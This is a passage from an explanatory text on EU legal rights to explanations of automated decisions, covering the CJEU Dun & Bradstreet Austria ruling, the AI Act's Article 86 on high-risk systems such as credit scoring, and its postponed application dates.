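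A legal summary, Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, describes a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles, not to the algorithm itself. According to the summary, the matter can go to private proceedings if trade secrets are at stake. A customer might therefore receive a claim about the decision without seeing all the evidence for it, much as the applicant could use a hypothesis while an auditor checked the table.

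The EU's AI Act covers several kinds of recipient. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021) found two purposes for explanation in the proposed version. One was to help the people operating a high-risk system interpret its output and override it if necessary. The other was to let providers and authorities check that the system complied with the law. In the loan example, the first purpose would serve the officer and the second the auditor.

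The EU's 2024 AI Act also gives people like the applicant a right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. People who believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention accuracy separately, but a bank that gave a false account of the system's role would not have explained that role.

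Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It is uncertain whether a refused applicant can already rely on Article 86, because it is in a different chapter from the main duties but applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.
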